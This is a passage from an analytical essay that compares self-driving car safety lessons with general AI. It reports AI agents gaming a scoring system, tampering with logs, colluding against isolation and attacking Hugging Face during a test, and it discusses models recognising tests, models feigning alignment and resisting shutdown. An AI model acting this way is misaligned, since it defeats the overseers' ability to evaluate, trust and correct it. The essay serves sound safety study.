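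In either case, a good objection to choosing cars is that researchers can now experiment on general-purpose agents directly, and lessons from those agents require less extrapolation to general AI. In 2016, Amodei wanted researchers to work on existing systems because they could test their ideas and try again. Self-driving cars were then among the most capable AI systems that anyone planned to deploy in public. Cars still have an advantage where the evidence is better, as with injuries that hospitals and police record independently of the company.

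A funder who doesn't know when general AI will arrive can back both kinds of project. Someone choosing a career can't split their time as easily, and should give more weight to what they are good at. An experienced crash investigator may be hard to replace on an AI incident team, whereas a new graduate who cares mainly about long-term risk would usually do better to start by working on AI agents. Working on self-driving cars remains a good choice for anyone who mainly wants to prevent road deaths, however soon general AI arrives.

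## What changes when the system is general

Each lesson from the record of self-driving cars depended on some feature of driving that made a failure easy to see, measure or repair. General AI has only some of these features, so anyone who applies the record to it has to decide which lessons to trust.

| Case | Lesson | Feature of driving it relied on | Does general AI share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
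| Uber's crash and Tesla's Autopilot | People stop watching a machine that rarely fails | An attentive person can see the hazard and knows what to do | Sometimes; a reviewer may read a command and still not understand its effects |
| Simulated traffic | A stronger learner can do worse on the real goal if the score is flawed | Designers can measure the real goal, such as commute time | Only for tasks with checkable answers |
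| The safe-distance rule | A fixed rule can limit software that nobody fully understands | Sensors measure gap and speed, and braking follows known physics | For some actions, such as deleting files, but not for harm in general |
| Waymo's crash record | Showing that failures are rare takes a huge number of trials | Crashes are hard to miss, each does limited harm, and human drivers provide a benchmark | Rarely |
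| Waymo and school buses | A repair can remove one cause and leave others | The buses had cameras that Waymo did not control | Rarely; most of the evidence is in the developer's logs |
| Cruise's crash | A company may leave out the worst part of what happened | Firefighters, bystanders and city officials could contradict the company | Often not; the Medicare breach had no visible victim |
| Borrowed standards | Writing out a safety argument exposes its gaps | A car has a narrow operating domain | Partly; developers can limit a model's access more easily than its purpose |

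The warnings in the second column apply to general systems better than the methods that produced them do. People who supervise an AI agent can lose concentration just as drivers do, but an investigator will find it harder to tell when that has happened. Critch and Krueger say that work on today's systems helps only if it generalises to more powerful ones, so whether work on self-driving cars helps depends on how a general system differs from a car.

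### No fixed task and no average driver

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because both do the same job over similar distances. A general system may do work that nobody did before, or far more of an existing task than people ever did. Suppose a company's staff send one email in 10,000 to the wrong person, and an AI agent does so once in 20,000. The agent is twice as reliable, but if the staff sent 10,000 emails a month and the agent sends a million, misdirected emails rise from one a month to 50.

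Human performance is a benchmark for some of the work, as in METR's time horizons for software tasks. But these measure ability rather than safety, and there is no equivalent of police crash reports for how often human programmers delete a customer's data or tamper with their own tests.

The right answer can also change while the system is in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, in which a Houston hospital invested $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so Watson relied on official guidelines and journal articles. In 2018, a very effective new drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised the lung cancer treatment guidelines. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

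A general system has to cope with such changes in every field at once, whereas Watson was built for one job. IBM had more success with a version of Watson that looked for patterns in genetic data, which is structured and consistent. Developers who control where people use a model can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing tasks with similar data.

Bajcsy and Fisac's more ambitious answer is to separate what people value from what they need. Values are goals a system should pursue as well as it can, while needs are limits it must never break. For instance, nobody can define the best financial advice for every user, but an engineer might be able to define a loss that a user couldn't recover from.

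This makes the specification much shorter, but the guarantee is still hard to provide. A system cannot determine what a user is thinking, so Bajcsy and Fisac want it to stay safe whatever the user does next. They call assurances that hold across many kinds of human behaviour an open problem, even for robots and cars.

### A system that can recognise a test

Thatcham could test Volvo's brakes with a moving dummy because the braking system had no special behaviour for tests. A language model might behave differently in tests if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that someone is testing it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

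If a model can recognise tests, passing them is weaker evidence that it will behave well in real use. Suppose it recognises nine out of ten test tasks and always behaves well in those. If it completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, only about 300 of them are evidence about real use. By the rule of three, the developer can then claim a failure rate below one in 100, rather than one in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the 3,000 successes are no evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

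Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this ability inside six openly available models. They used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the model's internal activity on one prompt from its activity on the other and averaged the differences across the pairs. This average gave a direction that represented the contrast between use and testing, and they could score any new prompt by how far the model's activity lay along it.

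Researchers tested a method that scores how test-like a text is, using real conversations and questions from a test of honesty. In all six models, at the layer where the method worked best, it scored a random test question higher than a random conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the best layer overstates the method's accuracy, and at some layers it did worse than guessing.

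The method could also be responding to how people word test questions rather than to a model recognising a test. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that such signals persist when researchers rewrite the prompts. Heidari and colleagues also found that pushing a model's activity in the test-like direction made it more likely to mention a test, so the signal affects what models write.

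Without that push, the models seldom mentioned a test. The researchers had another model read 3,000 answers from each of the six, and it found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The internal score barely predicted which answers would contain a sign. A developer who reads only a model's answers could therefore miss most of what the model has detected.

Training seems to make models express more of this awareness. In the larger of two Olmo models, the share of answers with some sign of it rose from 0.9% before the later stages of training to 6.1% after them. In the smaller model, it rose from 0.5% to 3.2%, though it was slightly higher partway through. Most of the signs were weak or ambiguous, so the figures are better evidence of a trend than of a serious problem in these models.

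The ability of models to detect tests has already been a serious problem in evaluations of frontier AI. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

One reply is that researchers can use the internal signal to build better tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is, while reading its internal activity does not. A developer could discard the tests that a model most easily recognizes as tests and write more realistic ones. This use is promising, but a detector that ranks seven pairs out of ten correctly is far too weak to certify that a model mistook a test for real use.

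Developers can also monitor models after release, when there is no test for them to recognise, but this monitoring, like Waymo's crash record, reveals a failure only after it has affected someone.

### Agents that work around their operators

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated together, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then cooperated for days to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn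 how the scoring worked.

In none of the self-driving car failures did the software conceal or alter evidence. People at Cruise left out of the company's briefings that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the NTSB could reconstruct Uber's crash because the driving software had no influence over which records survived. After an incident involving AI agents, an investigator has to ask whether the agents altered the evidence.

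Stopping the system raises a similar difficulty. Nothing in a self-driving car works to prevent a shutdown, but an off-switch is much harder to design for a system that is capable enough to know about the switch and can reach its goal only by staying on.

A reader who commented on an investigator's account of the attack, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator helped them do it. This explanation is simpler than hostility to OpenAI and fits what METR found about the agents' motive, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they were hostile. If it is right, the attack was an extreme case of reward hacking, which researchers had already studied in simulated traffic.

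Even if the cause of a failure is familiar, familiar safeguards may not work. After its crash, Uber could leave Volvo's braking system on and rely on it, because Uber's software would never search for a way to switch it off. A barrier around an agent has to hold against a system that does search for a way past it, possibly with hundreds of copies searching at once. Engineers can still build such barriers, but they have to test them against deliberate attempts to defeat them.

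Accident investigation carries over better to general systems. METR has called for independent inquiries into the root causes of serious misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the developer's planned repairs would remove the cause. The NTSB asked much the same questions in its Uber investigation. With general systems, investigators would also need to ask whether copies of a model colluded or deceived anyone.

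METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts. A thorough inquiry is useful only if people can recover from the next incident. The investigator writing on Planned Obsolescence, who stressed that the opinion was personal, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

### Failures that leave no second attempt

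Turing Award winner Yann LeCun expects AI to become safe the way aircraft did. In *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview from when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he mocks the idea that a superintelligent system would take over as soon as someone switched it on. He compares this to engineers in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people on board without testing it, and hoping it wouldn't explode. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. He adds that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

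*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as saying that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and planes have, but will not wipe out humanity. TIME's editor added a note to the interview that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made flying safe. Society could absorb those deaths and keep improving its aircraft. The comparison with AI holds only if AI's early failures are similarly limited, and LeCun's opponents don't accept that they will be.

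Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the opposing case in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He agrees that people can learn many things from weaker systems. But he argues that once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, the first attempt to align it has to succeed, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. He thinks researchers with unlimited attempts would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

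Yudkowsky does not think testing is enough. Researchers have to test systems at a level of ability where failure is survivable, and a problem may first appear above that level, or return after an early repair seemed to remove it. One such problem is a system that looks aligned in order to deceive its programmers. He puts this problem about halfway through the order in which the problems of superintelligence will appear, though he says this is a guess, and the argument is only as strong as that guess. If he is right and there are 20 problems, ten would appear only after systems had started to disguise their behaviour.

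The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that the critical attempt has to succeed but rejects the claim that people can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he complains that Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims. Yudkowsky also allows for some learning, so the disagreement is over how much of that learning will still apply to the critical attempt.

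Researchers can learn more by deliberately creating the later problems early, as Pan and colleagues did on a small scale with their flawed traffic rewards. Yudkowsky says that for this approach to work, researchers must predict the dangerous problems, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work in stronger ones. He doubts that anyone will manage all three.

The Hugging Face attack supports both sides to some extent. The agents tried to fool a scoring system and tamper with logs while their failures were still survivable, so at least one kind of deception appeared early enough for people to study, as Christiano's view predicts. But people learned about it from an attack on a real company, after the developer's isolation of its agents failed, rather than from anything like the orderly test flights in LeCun's comparison.

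LeCun also proposes hard-wiring a set of objectives into an AI system so that it could not produce an output that violated them, and he compares writing these objectives to writing laws. The safe-distance rule constrains a car in a similar way. If future AI had fixed limits and separate parts that engineers could understand one at a time, making it safe could closely resemble current work on self-driving cars, which involves extensive testing of how the parts interact on real roads.

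Today's frontier models are not built like that, and LeCun considers language models an "off-ramp" from the road to intelligent machines. His comparison is therefore mainly about systems that don't exist yet, which makes it hard to test. A further weakness of the analogy with law is that legislators can amend a law after someone has found a loophole in it, so this approach also relies on a second attempt.

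If some failures are irreversible, lessons from driving that people can apply before a failure are worth more than those they can apply only afterward. Uber rewrote its software after Elaine Herzberg's death, and Waymo learned of its school-bus fault from its cars' violations. Repairs like these need a failure first. A safety case, a limit on access or a deliberate search for faults can come before any harm, although each covers only the dangers that someone has thought of. Such safeguards have also failed in driving, as when the school-bus fault got through Waymo's release review, and people can study those failures without any further harm.

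### The case for continuity

These differences are easy to exaggerate. General AI is still software that companies build, test, sell and ask people to supervise, and self-driving cars may be a good guide to the ordinary ways those steps go wrong.

Cummings argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that the AI in cars and the AI in chatbots work on the same principles. A language model uses statistics to guess the next word, and driving software uses them to guess the next steering input. She writes that neither understands the situation, so both do badly when the world differs from their training data.

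Her best example is a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the rear would be, and had rejected correct lidar readings. In another crash, the software in a Cruise car turning left predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the junction and the other car hit it.

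Both kinds of system handle distribution shift badly, and Cummings is right that developers of language models should expect failures like the one with the bus. But poor understanding does not explain every failure. OpenAI's o3 planned to cheat on METR's task even though it could tell that the user didn't want this. Cummings also wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a car can kill you. That contrast was fair for the chatbots of 2023, but it is less reassuring now that agents can break into computer networks.

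Raji and Dobbe find continuity in organisations rather than algorithms. They compare problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, with real accidents. Uber and Tesla were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so technical failures were to be expected. The problem was that the safeguards for handling these failures did not work in practice. Uber's managers rarely used their video of operators, and the driver in Tesla's fatal 2016 crash in Florida could have overridden Autopilot at any time but relied on it too much to be ready.

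Treating Uber's safety culture as the official cause of the Tempe crash goes slightly too far, since the NTSB put the operator's inattention first and the software also had technical faults. Still, the same mix of technical and organizational failures recurs with general models, as when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. A better algorithm for detecting flattery and giving more weight to the testers would both have helped.

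There is also direct evidence of automation complacency outside cars. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable opinion of AI. In a clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours on their own after several months of AI assistance. Supervisors who lose their skill will miss errors even when they are paying attention, a problem that the Tempe crash did not reveal. Although neither study involved people approving an agent's actions, in both they checked the output of software that is usually right.

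Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make the broadest argument for continuity in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched for research on AI safety, narrowed almost 2,800 papers to 383, and sorted these by the risks they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and others with monitoring, deliberate attacks and keeping a learning system within safe limits. All of these have counterparts in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, so they see AI safety as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering. They don't dismiss the risk of extinction, but they argue that treating it as the whole subject drives away engineers who could help and leads people who doubt that the risk is real to resist safety measures.

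That complaint seems fair, and it supports the argument for preparation, since such engineers could bring experience with cars. But the review shows only that researchers work on familiar problems, not that familiar solutions will work on more powerful systems. Its method also somewhat favoured continuity. The search terms included words such as "robust", which engineers use in many fields, and the review left out the online forums where much of the discussion of long-term risk takes place. The search ended in November 2023, before the arrival of the agents that have since caused the most alarming incidents.

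Of the eight kinds of risk in the review, undesirable behaviour had the fewest papers. It includes systems that modify themselves, tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. These are also the risks for which driving is the least useful example.

Driving arguably requires software that behaves reliably in strange situations, but it does not require full alignment. That reliability is a real but limited form of AI safety, and general AI will need it too.

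What people want from a car is complicated, but it is only a small part of what they want in general. A robotaxi can carry its passengers safely without any understanding of honesty, privacy or other people's property, whereas an agent that works with a company's records needs to understand all three. The agent could process every unfamiliar file correctly and still send one to someone who had no right to see it.
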